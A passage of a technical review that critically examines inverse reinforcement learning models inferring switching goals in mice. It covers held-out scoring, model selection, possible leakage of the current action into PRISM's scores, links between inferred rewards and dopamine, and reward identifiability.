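A more serious problem is that the network's input at each step includes the action the animal takes at that step. For example, a mouse might turn left or right at random, while the model has one goal that gives a left turn a probability of 0.9 and another that gives a right turn a probability of 0.9. The network could assign every left turn to the first goal and every right turn to the second, so the mouse would seem to have two strong goals when it has neither. The model would then give each turn a probability of 0.9, for an average log-likelihood of −0.11, although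 predictions made without seeing the turn could not do better than −0.69 in the long run.

If the held-out scores use these goal probabilities, as the posterior formula suggests, they partly measure how well PRISM explains an action it has already been given. The smoothness penalties discourage such rapid switching in the labyrinth, but they were turned off in the frustration test. Giving the network only the earlier actions would remove the problem.

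Sheng and colleagues also tried a version with an explicit prior on how one goal follows another. It predicted behaviour about as well as PRISM but produced reward maps that were harder to interpret. They therefore prefer PRISM partly because its maps are easier to interpret, which is a weaker reason to believe the maps than better prediction would be.

A smaller memory would leave less room for such effects. A *reward machine* has a few memory states and rules for moving between them, and the reward depends on which state is active. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as storing just enough of the past that the reward no longer depends on anything earlier. A similar device for the frustrated traveller would need only seven memory states, for counts from zero to six, because the chance of switching stops rising at six. With 25 squares, that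 makes 175 cases, compared with 390,625 possible sequences of four squares.

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) work out what data an observer needs to infer such a machine without seeing rewards or memory states. They tested their method on simulated grids. It starts from information about the agent's policy, which is much harder to get from a mouse. In the active version, the observer also requests extensions of particular records.

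Two memory states, one for when water is available and one for when it is not, would describe the water port, but the mouse may not keep track of the 90-second wait. Rosenberg and colleagues report that many of the mice's fast, direct runs to the port went unrewarded because the wait was not yet over.

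## How are models with several goals compared with single-goal models?

Researchers usually compare models of an animal's goals by how well they predict behaviour that played no part in the fitting. They fit each model to most of the records, then calculate the probability it gives to the animal's actions in the rest. The *held-out log-likelihood* is the log of that probability, averaged over decisions:

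ℓ = (1/N) Σ log P(aₜ | the states up to step t and the actions before it), summing over the N held-out decisions

A score nearer zero is better. exp ℓ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the animal's actions. A score of −0.69 means that the model gave each action a probability of about 50% on average. A score of −1.39 means about 25%, which a model would get by guessing among four actions.

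Adding goals to a model can never worsen its best fit to the records used for fitting, because a second goal can be identical to the first. An extra goal improves the fit to new records only if it has captured a pattern that recurs in them.

### Three models, one record

Suppose again that a mouse turns left, left, left, right, right, right at a fork. A single-goal model that averages the earlier "water" and "home" policies predicts a left turn with probability 0.55 each time. The mixture and switching models keep the two policies separate and start with both goals equally likely. The switching model again assumes a 0.9 chance that the mouse keeps its goal from one turn to the next. The table shows the probability each model gives to each turn the mouse made, based only on the earlier turns.

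| Turn | Single averaged policy | Mixture model | Switching model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. left | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2. left | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 3. left | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 4. right | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 5. right | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 6. right | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Whole record | 0.0152 | 0.0024 | 0.0196 |
| Log-likelihood per turn | −0.70 | −1.00 | −0.66 |

The mixture model ranks last, although it has two goals and the averaged policy has one. After three left turns it gives "water" a probability of 99%, so it gives the right turns that follow a very low probability. The model allows only one goal per record, so it cannot represent a change of goal. It can only shift probability to the other goal for the whole record, which takes several more turns.

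The switching model fits the record best, but it makes the record only 1.3 times as likely as the averaged policy does. It does much worse than the averaged policy on the fourth turn, when the mouse changes direction, but better on four others. An observer who knew when the goal changed would give the record a probability of 0.37. The switching model has to divide its probability among all possible sequences of goals, and its prior probability for the correct sequence is only 3%.

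A small margin can be strong evidence if there are enough data. A factor of 1.3 per record would multiply to more than 100 billion over 100 records like this one.

However, the switching model also has an advantage unrelated to goals, because its predictions depend on earlier turns. Over a long recording, a mouse that behaved as the switching model assumes would go left about 73% of the time after a left turn and 33% after a right turn. A single-goal model that included the previous turn in its state could learn these two figures, and would then give this record a probability of 0.035, higher than any model in the table. If the mouse really has two goals, the switching model will predict better on average over many records. But if it is compared only with a single-goal model that has no memory, its better predictions could be due to either the goals or the memory.

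### Choosing the number of goals

A single split of the records may favour one model by chance. In *five-fold cross-validation*, researchers divide the records into five parts, hold out each part in turn and average the five scores. Sheng and colleagues did this with the 238 labyrinth records, so each held-out part had about 48 records, or 24,000 decisions. All the records came from the same ten mice, so this tests whether a model can predict another part of the night for a mouse it has already been fitted to, which is easier than predicting the decisions of a mouse held out entirely.

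Zhu and colleagues give a clear example of overfitting in a different task. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the rewarded spout changed once a mouse was choosing well. The model's state was the mouse's choices and their outcomes over the last few trials. With one goal, the model predicted held-out data better as this history grew to three trials, then worse as it grew longer. Three trials allow 64 states, but five allow 1,024, with an average of only about five of the roughly 5,600 recorded trials per state.

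Zhu and colleagues then kept the history at three trials and added goals, which substantially improved the predictions. This is one of the fairer comparisons because the models used the same data, solver and recent history, although the hidden goals still gave the models with more goals some memory of earlier trials.

The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) penalises extra goals directly instead of relying on held-out data:

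BIC = p log n − 2 log L

Here p is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, n is the number of decisions, and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. A lower BIC is better. In the labyrinth, each goal's reward function adds 508 adjustable numbers. The selected visits that Zhu and colleagues used contain about 4,000 decisions, so an extra goal must raise the log-likelihood by about 0.53 per decision to lower the BIC. A second goal can add that much on short trips to the water and back, because the model then strongly favors one option at each junction instead of giving the options nearly equal probabilities. Zhu and colleagues chose two goals because that gave the lowest BIC.

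The BIC's penalty per decision shrinks as the data grow. With the 95,000 decisions in each of PRISM's training sets, an extra goal would need to improve the score by only about 0.03 per decision to be worth including. At that threshold, PRISM's training scores would favour five goals. The number of goals selected using the BIC therefore depends on how long researchers watched the mice as well as on how the mice behaved.

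Researchers have also used their own judgement to choose the number of goals. For the two-spout task, two or three goals looked reasonable by the BIC, and Zhu and colleagues chose the three-goal model because that model was easier to interpret biologically. The table shows the results for thirsty mice in the labyrinth.

| Model | Records | Goals tried | Held-out score as goals are added | Goals reported |
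|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL | 200 selected visits | 1–4 | Levels off from two | 2 |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | The same 200 visits | 1–4 | Improves markedly | 2 |
| Discrete dynamic IRL | Most of the night, one mouse at a time | 1–4 | Levels off around three | 3 |
| SWIRL | 238 records of 500 steps | 2–5 | Levels off beyond four | 3 |
| PRISM | The same 238 records | 1–6 | Still improving at six | 3 |

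In two of these cases, the extra goal nearly duplicated another one. When Ashwood and colleagues allowed a third map, they got a second water map. When Ke and colleagues allowed a fourth map, the model mainly split exploration between two similar maps. Leaving out a near-duplicate makes a paper easier to read but does not show how many goals a mouse has.

### What the labyrinth scores amount to

Sheng and colleagues give the most detailed scores.

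| Goals in PRISM | Training score | Held-out score | Average probability per held-out action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.868 | −0.871 | 42% |
| 2 | −0.754 | −0.760 | 47% |
| 3 | −0.638 | −0.646 | 52% |
| 4 | −0.581 | −0.587 | 56% |
| 5 | −0.537 | −0.546 | 58% |
| 6 | −0.512 | −0.521 | 59% |

The reported result for SWIRL with three goals and a history of two places is −0.73, or 48%. So PRISM with three goals gives the mice's actions an average probability four percentage points higher than SWIRL does, and ten points higher than single-goal PRISM does.

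The training and held-out scores are very close, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the benefit of extra goals. But the scores do not justify stopping at three goals, because each added goal still improves them. Going from three goals to six gains 0.125, more than PRISM's lead of 0.084 over SWIRL. Sheng and colleagues write that the scores level off from four goals, but elsewhere in the paper they say that the improvement continues. They also chose three because they expected water-seeking, homing and exploration, and because SWIRL's main results used three.

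### Why scores from different papers don't line up

Ashwood and colleagues report scores in bits, which use base-2 logarithms. A score of −1 means an average probability of 50% in bits but 37% in natural logarithms. Jha and colleagues plot scores on a scale from −1.4 to −0.9 without stating the unit. That range would be 25% to 41% in natural logarithms and 38% to 54% in bits, so comparing these scores with PRISM's would be a mistake. PRISM's unit is also unstated, but its scores are probably in natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning.

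The papers also differ in what counts as a decision. Ashwood and colleagues and Jha and colleagues recorded the mouse's position once a second, so a mouse that lingers at a node is counted as deciding several times to stay. Ke and colleagues used the sequence of nodes the mouse visited. Averages per decision are therefore not comparable between the two methods, even when they are in the same unit.

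The choice of records matters even more. The 200 selected visits, each about 20 steps long, follow similar paths, so a held-out visit is likely to resemble many of the training visits, which makes it easier to predict. Ke and colleagues consider their own 500-step records a much harder test. Zhu and colleagues' scores come from the selected visits, so they are comparable with dynamic IRL's scores but not with SWIRL's or PRISM's.

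Even on the same records, one method may do better than another because of its solver, not its goals. For example, hierarchical inverse Q-learning did better than dynamic IRL in the simulated grid when each had only one goal. A safer comparison is how much a method improves when the same researchers give it more goals. On the thirsty mice's visits, hierarchical inverse Q-learning improved a lot with extra goals, while dynamic IRL improved little.

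### Tuning on the test data

Ashwood and colleagues fitted dynamic IRL to 160 visits and held out 40. They used those 40 both to choose settings, such as the discount factor and the number of maps, and to compute the scores they reported. Jha and colleagues also used their held-out data, a fifth of each mouse's steps, to choose settings. Zhu and colleagues ran each of their own models from ten random starting points and kept the run with the best test-set score.

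This makes the scores too optimistic, because some settings or starting points do well on a particular test set by luck. If luck alone separated ten runs, the best would on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The usual remedy is a third set of records, which researchers use only once, after making all their choices.

The selected visits are so few that chance could easily affect the comparison between models. Forty visits contain about 800 decisions, so if the log-likelihoods of single decisions have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard error of at least 0.035. Chance may explain why two papers disagree about the mice with water in their cage. Ashwood and colleagues found that dynamic IRL predicted these mice best with two maps. Zhu and colleagues ran the same code on the same visits and found no benefit from a second map.

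Luck of this size is unlikely to explain the largest gaps, such as the one between dynamic IRL and the fixed-reward models that Ashwood and colleagues compared it with. But it could easily affect whether a model with two goals scores better than one with three, or which of two similar methods scores better.

### How strong were the single-goal models?

Those fixed-reward models were easy to beat. The researchers simulated 200 visits with each fitted model, and the simulated mice reached the water in 191 visits under dynamic IRL but in none under either fixed-reward model. This failure is partly inherent to the fixed-reward models, because each visit starts at the exit, and a fixed reward large enough to bring a mouse home also discourages it from leaving. But a single-goal model could avoid the problem if its state included whether the mouse had already been to the port.

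The four versions of SWIRL isolate the effect of history well, but Ke and colleagues' single-goal model used only the current place. They did not test a single-goal model with a history of two or more places, so their results cannot separate the benefit of several goals from the benefit of history.

In recordings of mice in an empty arena, the single-goal model seems to have done no better than guessing. It scored −2.206 at predicting which of nine behaviours, such as grooming or sniffing, came next. If this is an average log-likelihood in natural logarithms, as its size suggests, guessing evenly among the nine would have scored slightly better, at −2.197. Outperforming this model is therefore weak evidence that the mice had several goals.

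A rough calculation raises the same doubt about the labyrinth. A random walker visits each node in proportion to the number of corridors that meet there, so it is at a dead end on about a quarter of its steps. A model based only on the floor plan would assign each way out of a junction a probability of one third and always predict turning back at a dead end. If mice are at dead ends as often as a random walker, this model would score about −0.82, better than PRISM's −0.871 with one goal.

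Rosenberg and colleagues' best goal-free models left 1.24 bits of uncertainty at each junction during exploration. Over all steps, this gives a score of about −0.64, about the same as PRISM's −0.646 with three goals. This estimate assumes that every recorded step is a move to a new node, and would change if some steps show a mouse staying put. The scores are still close enough that the comparison should include a habit model, which the published tests of SWIRL and PRISM in the labyrinth did not.

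Wang and colleagues evaluated methods differently for the labyrinth, by comparing the reward maps each method inferred with two reference maps. They built a "perfect" map by hand, with a peak of 1 at the water port for the water-seeking task, and filled a second map with random numbers. This comparison avoids the problems with likelihood scores, but the perfect map contains only what the researchers expected a thirsty mouse to want.

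### Does PRISM's score include the answer?

A fair prediction of an action uses only what came before it. Ke and colleagues meet this condition by calculating the test score from the forward pass, which gives the product of step-by-step predictions like those for the six turns.

PRISM may not meet this requirement, because its network also receives the current action. Sheng and colleagues give no formula for the test score and no link to code, so it is unclear whether they withheld the current action during testing. *Inverse Q-learning*, released by the GitHub user haozhu10015, contains code for the solver inside PRISM, but covers only the single-goal case. Sheng and colleagues describe their method as one for complete records, with every action available in advance, and leave step-by-step inference of goals to future work. This makes it more likely, but not certain, that the scores use the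 current action.

Their robot-arm experiment provides stronger evidence. They used BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control to grasp and move objects. They sorted the camera images into 2,048 states and the arm's movements into 32 actions, then fitted PRISM without its smoothness penalties.

| Goals in PRISM | Held-out score | Average probability per action | Single-goal probability × number of goals |
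|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.522 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | −1.813 | 16.3% | 16.1% |
| 3 | −1.430 | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| 4 | −1.166 | 31.2% | 32.1% |
| 5 | −0.969 | 37.9% | 40.2% |
| 6 | −0.824 | 43.9% | 48.2% |

The scores keep rising as goals are added, with no sign of levelling off. Compared with a single goal, two goals double the average probability, three triple it, and six multiply it by about five and a half.

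This is almost the largest improvement possible. For any K policies, a single policy can give each action the average of their K probabilities, which is at least 1/K of the highest one. So even an observer who saw each action before picking the goal that explained it best could beat the best single policy by at most a factor of K per action, or log K in log-likelihood. With two goals, PRISM's improvement slightly exceeds this limit, which is possible only because the fitted single-goal policy was not the best one.

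Scores this close to the limit require that the goals share hardly any actions in the same state and that the network pick the right goal at almost every step. A network given the current action can do this easily, but one given only the past would have to predict, almost without error, which group of movements the operator was about to choose from. Arm movements are smooth, so some prediction is possible, but near-perfect prediction is implausible. Most likely, the robot-arm scores were computed with the network already given the action being predicted.

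If so, the four "intentions" that Sheng and colleagues describe in these recordings (approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling) may be little more than groups of similar movements. They identify grasping by the closing gripper and idling by small adjustments. They show four goals rather than six because the segments became too short to interpret with five or more.

The labyrinth scores are much further from the limit, perhaps because of the smoothness penalties. Three goals raise the average probability by a factor of 1.25, when the limit is 3. But even a slight leak could account for PRISM's entire lead over SWIRL, which is 0.084, less than a tenth of the maximum gain from three goals (log 3).

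Sheng and colleagues suggest that their results show discrete goal switching in both biological and artificial agents. But people chose every movement of the robot arm, so even a fair score on these recordings would be evidence about the operators' goals, not a machine's.

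## Do the inferred goals match anything in the animal?

A model can predict an animal's next move and still be wrong about what the animal wants, so researchers have looked for other signs that an inferred goal is real. A change of goal might coincide with an event that matters to the animal, such as a drink. The inferred reward might rise and fall with a brain signal. Simulated animals that pursue the goal might behave like real ones over long stretches. The most convincing test would be to move the water or change how thirsty the animal is, and check whether the model predicts how the animal responds.

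### Changes of goal at the water port

Ke and colleagues found with SWIRL that stretches labelled "water" in the labyrinth ended around a visit to the port. Sheng and colleagues similarly report that the goal changes PRISM infers line up with visits to the port and to home when its smoothness penalties are switched on.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each model was fitted to a path that already includes these visits. A model may need a new label just to fit the mouse's turn at a dead end. Researchers could check this by counting how often the label changes at dead ends without water.

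A better test would compare rewarded and unrewarded visits to the water port, which look the same on a map of the maze. Many visits go unrewarded because of the 90-second wait. If the "water" goal represents thirst, a mouse that got nothing should return to that goal sooner than one that has just drunk. If the label only follows the mouse's location, drinking should make no difference.

### Dopamine in an empty arena

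Ke and colleagues also compared inferred rewards with dopamine, a brain chemical central to learning from reward. The recordings came from *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues, 2023), in which mice wandered around a featureless arena in the dark, with no task or reward. Software divided their movements into "syllables", short units such as rearing, grooming or pausing, with a median length of 0.4 seconds. A fluorescent sensor measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region that helps combine movements into sequences.

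Nearly every syllable came with a burst of dopamine, about as large as the burst when a mouse ate an unexpected chocolate chip. After a large burst, the mouse used that syllable more over the next few minutes. Its choice of syllables also became less predictable over the next few seconds. But the bursts varied a lot between instances of the same syllable, and a classifier could not identify the syllable from the dopamine.

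Ke and colleagues took 159 records of 300 steps each from this experiment. They kept the nine most common syllables and merged immediate repeats into one. In their model, the state is the current syllable and the action is the next one. The version of SWIRL that predicted best had five goals.

| Goal | What it mainly rewards | Correlation with dopamine | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
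| 1 | Pausing, while still allowing other movements | 0.40 | 16% |
| 2 | Staying active, with little pausing or grooming | 0.04 | 0.2% |
| 3 | Pausing, and not leaving a pause | 0.18 | 3% |
| 4 | Sniffing | 0.48 | 23% |
| 5 | Pausing, and not leaving a pause | 0.27 | 7% |

The last column is the squared correlation. The matches for goals 1 and 4 are interesting because the model was given only the movements. Goal 2 has essentially no match.

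How often a mouse makes each movement, or "syllable", could explain much of the match between inferred rewards and dopamine. Other things being equal, IRL assigns more reward to syllables that an animal uses often. Markowitz and colleagues found that mice used syllables more when those syllables came with more dopamine, so a count of each syllable might correlate with dopamine too. The match would be more persuasive if the inferred rewards correlated with dopamine better than the logarithms of these counts do.

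It is also unclear what counts as a goal here. In the labyrinth, a reward at the water port corresponds to a place outside the mouse that it could reach by many routes, whereas a reward for pausing nearly restates that the mouse pauses. Ke and colleagues note that goals 3 and 5 become more common late in the records, which fits the earlier finding that mice slow down over time. But a model fitted to slowing movements would have to represent the slowing somehow, whatever the mouse wanted.

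Markowitz and colleagues interpret dopamine here as a teaching signal that strengthens what the mouse has just done. The size of a dopamine burst was related to later use of the same syllable, but hardly to that of the syllables around it. This looks more like reinforcing one movement than pursuing an outcome that several movements lead to.

### One reward that varies

Ke and colleagues compared dopamine with rewards that have one fixed value for each move under each goal. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) instead infer a probability distribution of rewards for each move, because dopamine varies between instances of the same move. Their model has only one set of these distributions and doesn't include changes of goal.

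Most IRL methods compare the average total reward of the real agent with that of the fitted policy. Wu and colleagues compare the whole distributions of total reward, using

violation = ∫ max(0, F_mouse(z) − F_model(z)) dz, over all possible totals z

Here F_mouse(z) is the probability that the mouse's total reward is z or less, and F_model(z) is the same probability for the fitted policy. If the violation is zero, the mouse is at least as likely as the policy to exceed any given total. The method looks for rewards that make the violation small and stay close to a prior distribution.

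Suppose one spout always gives one drop of water, while another gives either none or two with equal probability. A mouse that always chooses the first spout and a policy that always chooses the second would have the same average, one drop. But the violation is 0.5, because F_mouse is 1 and F_model is 0.5 for every total from one drop up to two.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a simulated traveller that could go to either of two rewarding places, the second of which had a very variable reward. The traveller disliked risk and chose the reliable place in nine of ten records. The method identified both places and the variability of the second because it also assumed that the traveller disliked risk. Without that assumption, a lower average reward at the second place would explain the same choices.

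They then applied the method to 159 records from the arena, this time with ten syllables. The average inferred reward correlated with average dopamine at about 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. A fixed reward had a weaker correlation. The inferred reward distributions also resembled the dopamine distributions more closely than those from an older Bayesian method.

The match in shape depends partly on Wu and colleagues' choice of a skewed distribution. They chose it because, they write, reward-related dopamine signals in rodents are known to be skewed to the left. Yet they describe the recorded distributions as often skewed to the right, with several peaks, and the distribution they chose can have only one peak. They do not claim to have recovered the one correct reward.

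These results also give little support to the idea of several goals. SWIRL's five correlations average 0.27, about the same as the 0.3 that Wu and colleagues obtained with one set of rewards, though the comparison is rough because the two studies prepared the data differently. Wu and colleagues also point out that, in the original study, a simulated learner reproduced the mice's transitions between syllables using average dopamine as its reward.

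### Switching without any reward

An animal could switch between patterns of action without having a different goal for each. The *autoregressive hidden Markov model* describes behaviour this way. For the arena, it learns directly from the records how likely each syllable is to follow another in each hidden mode. A *recurrent* version also lets the current syllable affect the chance of changing mode. Ke and colleagues found that all four versions of SWIRL predicted the held-out records better than either model. They conclude that learning rewards helps to explain the behaviour.

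This conclusion is doubtful, because in the arena the two kinds of model can represent the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust pointed out that any table of next-syllable probabilities can be turned into a reward function by taking logarithms. The simplest version of SWIRL can therefore match anything the ordinary autoregressive model does, and vice versa. The same holds for the recurrent model and the version of SWIRL in which changes of goal depend on the current syllable.

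The difference in scores must therefore come from how the models were fitted. Inferring a reward may discourage overfitting, because a single reward affects the value of many earlier moves. That would be mild evidence that the mice plan ahead. Alternatively, SWIRL may have had better settings. For example, Ke and colleagues tuned a temperature that controls how random its choices are.

Setting the discount factor to zero would help separate these explanations. SWIRL would then give no weight to later syllables, so it would be copying actions with the same fitting procedure as before. Ke and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.7 and got very similar results, which suggests that the distant future matters little here.

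The single-goal model's score of −2.206 is another reason for caution, because it is no better than an even guess among nine syllables. A syllable never follows itself in these records, so an even guess among the other eight would score much higher, at −2.08. A single reward function could represent either that guess or the real frequency of each move, so the poor score suggests a problem with the fit.

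### Three ways to choose a spout

It is easier to say what the mice wanted in the two-spout task that Zhu and colleagues studied, because the mice were thirsty and choosing where to drink. The rewarded spout changed after at least 20 trials, once a mouse had chosen correctly on 75% of the last 15. Zhu and colleagues fitted three "intentions" to 64 sessions. Overall, the mice chose correctly 74% of the time.

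| Intention | Typical behaviour | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stay after a reward, switch after an error | 86% |
| Disengaged | Stay after a reward, choose at random after an error | 64% |
| Exploration | Switch after every trial, rewarded or not | 56% |

"Exploration" appeared mostly right after the rewarded spout changed and lasted only a few trials. The more likely "exploitation" was at the end of one block, the more likely "exploration" was at the start of the next. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that the mice were exploring deliberately, with a good understanding of the task.

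The percentages do not confirm that the intentions are real, because the model infers which intention was active from the mouse's choices. A mouse that always stays after a reward and switches after an error will be wrong only on the first trial after the spout changes. With at least 20 trials between changes, it is correct at least 95% of the time. The model tends to assign trials that fit this rule to "exploitation", so those trials are bound to include many correct choices.

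All three patterns are also compatible with one constant desire for water. A mouse may switch spouts because it suspects that the water has moved, or choose at random because it is not paying attention. Zhu and colleagues describe the three policies as different strategies in the task, and "strategies" seems a better word for them than "goals".

Other work on mouse choices supports this interpretation. Neuroscience News' *Mice in Maze Shed New Light on Rodent Learning and Cognition* summarises a study of a similar task, in which mice combined exploration with a rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss. It suggests that mice may be innately sceptical that rewards will stay consistent, which is an explanation based on beliefs. *Mice exhibit stochastic and efficient action switching during probabilistic decision making* (Beron, Neufeld and colleagues, 2022) found that theoretical,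 algorithmic and purely descriptive models were equivalent accounts of mouse choices in a two-option task. If such different models make equivalent predictions, we cannot tell from a good prediction which of them describes what the mouse is doing.

Mice sometimes seem to want information for its own sake. Thau (2026), in *Wouldn't you like to know?*, reports that mice usually prefer odours that reveal whether a reward is coming over odours that reveal nothing. New findings suggest that their brains represent the desire for information separately from the reward. So "exploration" could be a real goal in some tasks. One could test this with the two spouts by letting the mice drink their fill beforehand. A mouse that switches spouts only to find water should then lose interest in switching, while a curious mouse might continue.

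The "explore" maps from the labyrinth describe this kind of curiosity poorly. They assign a fixed reward to each place, or to each way of arriving there, but a mouse has less to learn from a place it has just inspected.

### Strategies and motifs

A talk abstract in World Wide's *Choice Data* describes Ashwood's earlier work on hundreds of thousands of choices made by mice. Mice make errors even when a decision is easy, and researchers had usually treated these errors as random lapses. Ashwood argues that the mice instead switch between engaged and disengaged strategies within a session.

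The model behind this result has hidden modes that follow one another much as goals do in a switching IRL model, but no rewards. In each mode k, the probability of choosing right is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−wₖ · x))

Here x lists what might influence the choice, such as the strength of a visual signal and the previous choice, and wₖ lists the weight each one has in mode k. Suppose a signal of strength 1 appears on the right. A mouse that gives it a weight of 3 chooses right 95% of the time, while one that gives it a weight of 0.2 does so only 55% of the time. Both might want the reward equally, but the second makes little use of the signal.

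Wang and colleagues offer another alternative, in which behaviour is a changing blend of reusable motifs. The long-run value of an action at step t is

Qₜ(s, a) = Σ uₖ(t) φₖ(s, a), summing over the motifs k

Here φₖ(s, a) measures how strongly motif k favours action a in state s, and uₖ(t) is the weight of that motif at step t. The model learns the motifs from how actions change the animal's state, then finds the weights that best explain the animal's choices. When a mouse sniffs while walking, two motifs can have large weights at once, whereas a switching model has to use one label or add a new one for the combination.

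In recordings of freely moving mice, a small neural network using the motif weights reproduced human labels for the behaviour more accurately than three alternative methods did. Wang and colleagues also studied monkeys that copied figures on a touchscreen. The researchers learned 19 groups of strokes from copies of simple shapes, then looked for the same strokes in copies of unfamiliar figures. About 87% of the strokes in the new figures closely matched one of the groups, compared with 90% for a method that used human labels.

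The monkeys had the same task throughout, copying the figure, but made a series of distinct strokes. A model that allowed several goals might well assign a different one to each type of stroke. The same error could occur with mice in the arena, where an animal may switch from sniffing to grooming without changing its goal.

Motifs do not rule out goals, though. Wang and colleagues can calculate a reward from the same motifs by subtracting the part of each action's value that comes from the future, as they did for the labyrinth. Because a motif reflects which moves lead where, the motifs in the labyrinth probably depend more on its layout than on how a mouse moves its body. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that matching motifs to brain activity still requires experiments.

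### Letting the model run

When a model predicts one move at a time, it starts from the animal's real position at every step. In a simulation, each move starts where the last simulated move ended, so mistakes carry forward. If a model gives each of six correct turns a probability of 0.9, its simulated mouse will get all six right only 53% of the time. Long simulations can therefore expose errors that have little effect on the average score. In Ashwood's comparison, for example, the fixed-reward models could not get a simulated mouse to the water.

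*Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used this test along with held-out prediction. Its framework can infer objectives that switch abruptly or change gradually with experience. In mice catching crickets, it found a small set of objectives that the animals switched between during each trial. In mice learning a labyrinth with cues, it inferred how rewards changed as the animals learned. In both cases, the model predicted held-out actions and generated long stretches of behaviour that shared key features with the real animals' behaviour.

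Hunting is a promising setting for this research because a cricket moves, so a mouse cannot catch it by repeating a memorised route. A model that has only learned which way mice turn in certain places should therefore do badly. The labyrinth results are harder to interpret, because a mouse that is learning what a cue means may start to approach the right place without wanting the reward any more than before.

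A simulation can also be realistic without goals. Rosenberg and colleagues built a simulated walker from a few turning habits, and it explored the labyrinth almost as efficiently as real mice. A simulation is much better evidence for a goal if it stays realistic in a situation other than the one it was fitted to.

### Changing the thirst and moving the water

Markowitz and colleagues did intervene on the brain, using light to trigger dopamine release whenever a mouse performed a chosen syllable. The mouse then used that syllable more often, and the increase outlasted the stimulation, according to the review *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*. The effect varied between syllables and between mice, but the natural relationship between dopamine and behaviour predicted these differences well. This shows that dopamine influences what mice do, but it does not test the goals that Ke and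 colleagues inferred from behaviour with SWIRL, because they did not use those goals to predict the effect of the stimulation.

The labyrinth data include a comparison that resembles an intervention on thirst. The inferred reward at the water port was large for the thirsty mice but not for the mice with water in their cage. However, the port was off for the second group, so these mice also had nothing to gain by visiting it. The researchers also fitted the groups separately, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did with fed and starved worms. A stricter test would fit a model to thirsty mice, then use it to predict what the same mice do once they are no longer thirsty.

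Psychologists have long used tests of this kind to separate goals from habits. Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026) describe two in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*. In *outcome devaluation*, an animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for example by letting the animal eat its fill. The animal is then given the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivers food. If the animal presses less, it must have been acting on an expectation of that food. After long training, animals may keep pressing regardless, which suggests a habit. In *latent learning*, an animal explores a maze without a reward, and the experimenter later adds one to see whether the animal can use what it learned.

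The labyrinth equivalent of devaluation would be to let a mouse drink before it enters, then watch what it does before it next reaches the port. If the inferred goals are right, the "water" goal should be active less often, while the maps for home and exploration should still predict behaviour when those goals are active. A mouse with a strong habit would keep running to the port. A drop in the "water" goal would not be decisive on its own, because a model that switches between copied action patterns could also include thirst as a reason to switch. *The Switchmaze* (Karnani, 2024) describes a device for measuring how mice switch between drives such as drinking and feeding, which could suit such experiments.

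Moving the water would distinguish inferred rewards from copied actions more clearly. Suppose a researcher moves the water port to a dead end in the other half of the labyrinth and lets the mouse find it. The inferred reward is tied to a location in the maze, so the researcher must first move it to the new port, which assumes that the reward represented water and not something else about the old location. The model can then work out a new route without further fitting.

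Suppose the model with a goal gives each of the six correct turns to the new port a probability of 0.9. A model that copies actions has no pattern for running there, so it may do no better than to treat the run as exploration and give each of the three options at a junction a probability of one third. A direct run to the new port would then be about 390 times as likely under the model with a goal (0.9⁶ divided by (1/3)⁶). Both models might predict runs to the old port equally well, in which case recording more of those runs would not help tell the models apart. If the mouse kept returning to the old port even after learning where the water was, that would be evidence against the inferred goal.

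Mice are capable of this kind of flexible behaviour. Pereira and colleagues built a maze from a six-by-six grid of towers joined by removable walkways. On each trial, a light marked a randomly chosen tower as the source of water. Across 59,651 recorded journeys, the mice strongly favoured the shortest available route, even when it meant first moving away from the goal. On the later layouts, they chose the shortest route at a rate well above chance in their first session.

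To explain the choices, Pereira and colleagues gave each possible move a score based on how much closer it brought the mouse to the goal, both in a straight line and along the walkways, and whether it avoided a U-turn. A softmax turned these scores into probabilities. The U-turn term represents a habit of movement separately from the goal, and a similar term would also be useful in models of the labyrinth.

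The experimenters chose the goal on every trial, so this experiment also has known correct answers, which the labyrinth lacks. Researchers could leave the lights out of the data given to an IRL model and test whether it can infer from each path which tower the mouse was trying to reach and when the goal changed. If every tower were equally likely, a random guess at the tower would be right about once in 36 attempts.

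## Why do the same actions fit different goals?

Even perfect knowledge of an animal's policy would not reveal its reward function. Suppose an observer knows the exact probability of every action in every state, as well as the plan of the maze and the discount factor. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the observer can still choose any number V(s) for each state, and that the reward

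r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over possible next states s′

will produce exactly the policy π.

To prove this, we substitute the reward into the soft Bellman equation, which cancels the last term and leaves Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s), so exp Q(s, a) equals π(a | s) exp V(s). The probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1, so these terms add up to exp V(s), whose logarithm is V(s). The chosen numbers therefore solve the equation, which has only one solution. The softmax formula then divides π(a | s) exp V(s) by exp V(s), which gives back π(a | s). Rawat and Rust's perfectly fitting reward, built from the logarithms of the action probabilities, is the case where V is zero everywhere.

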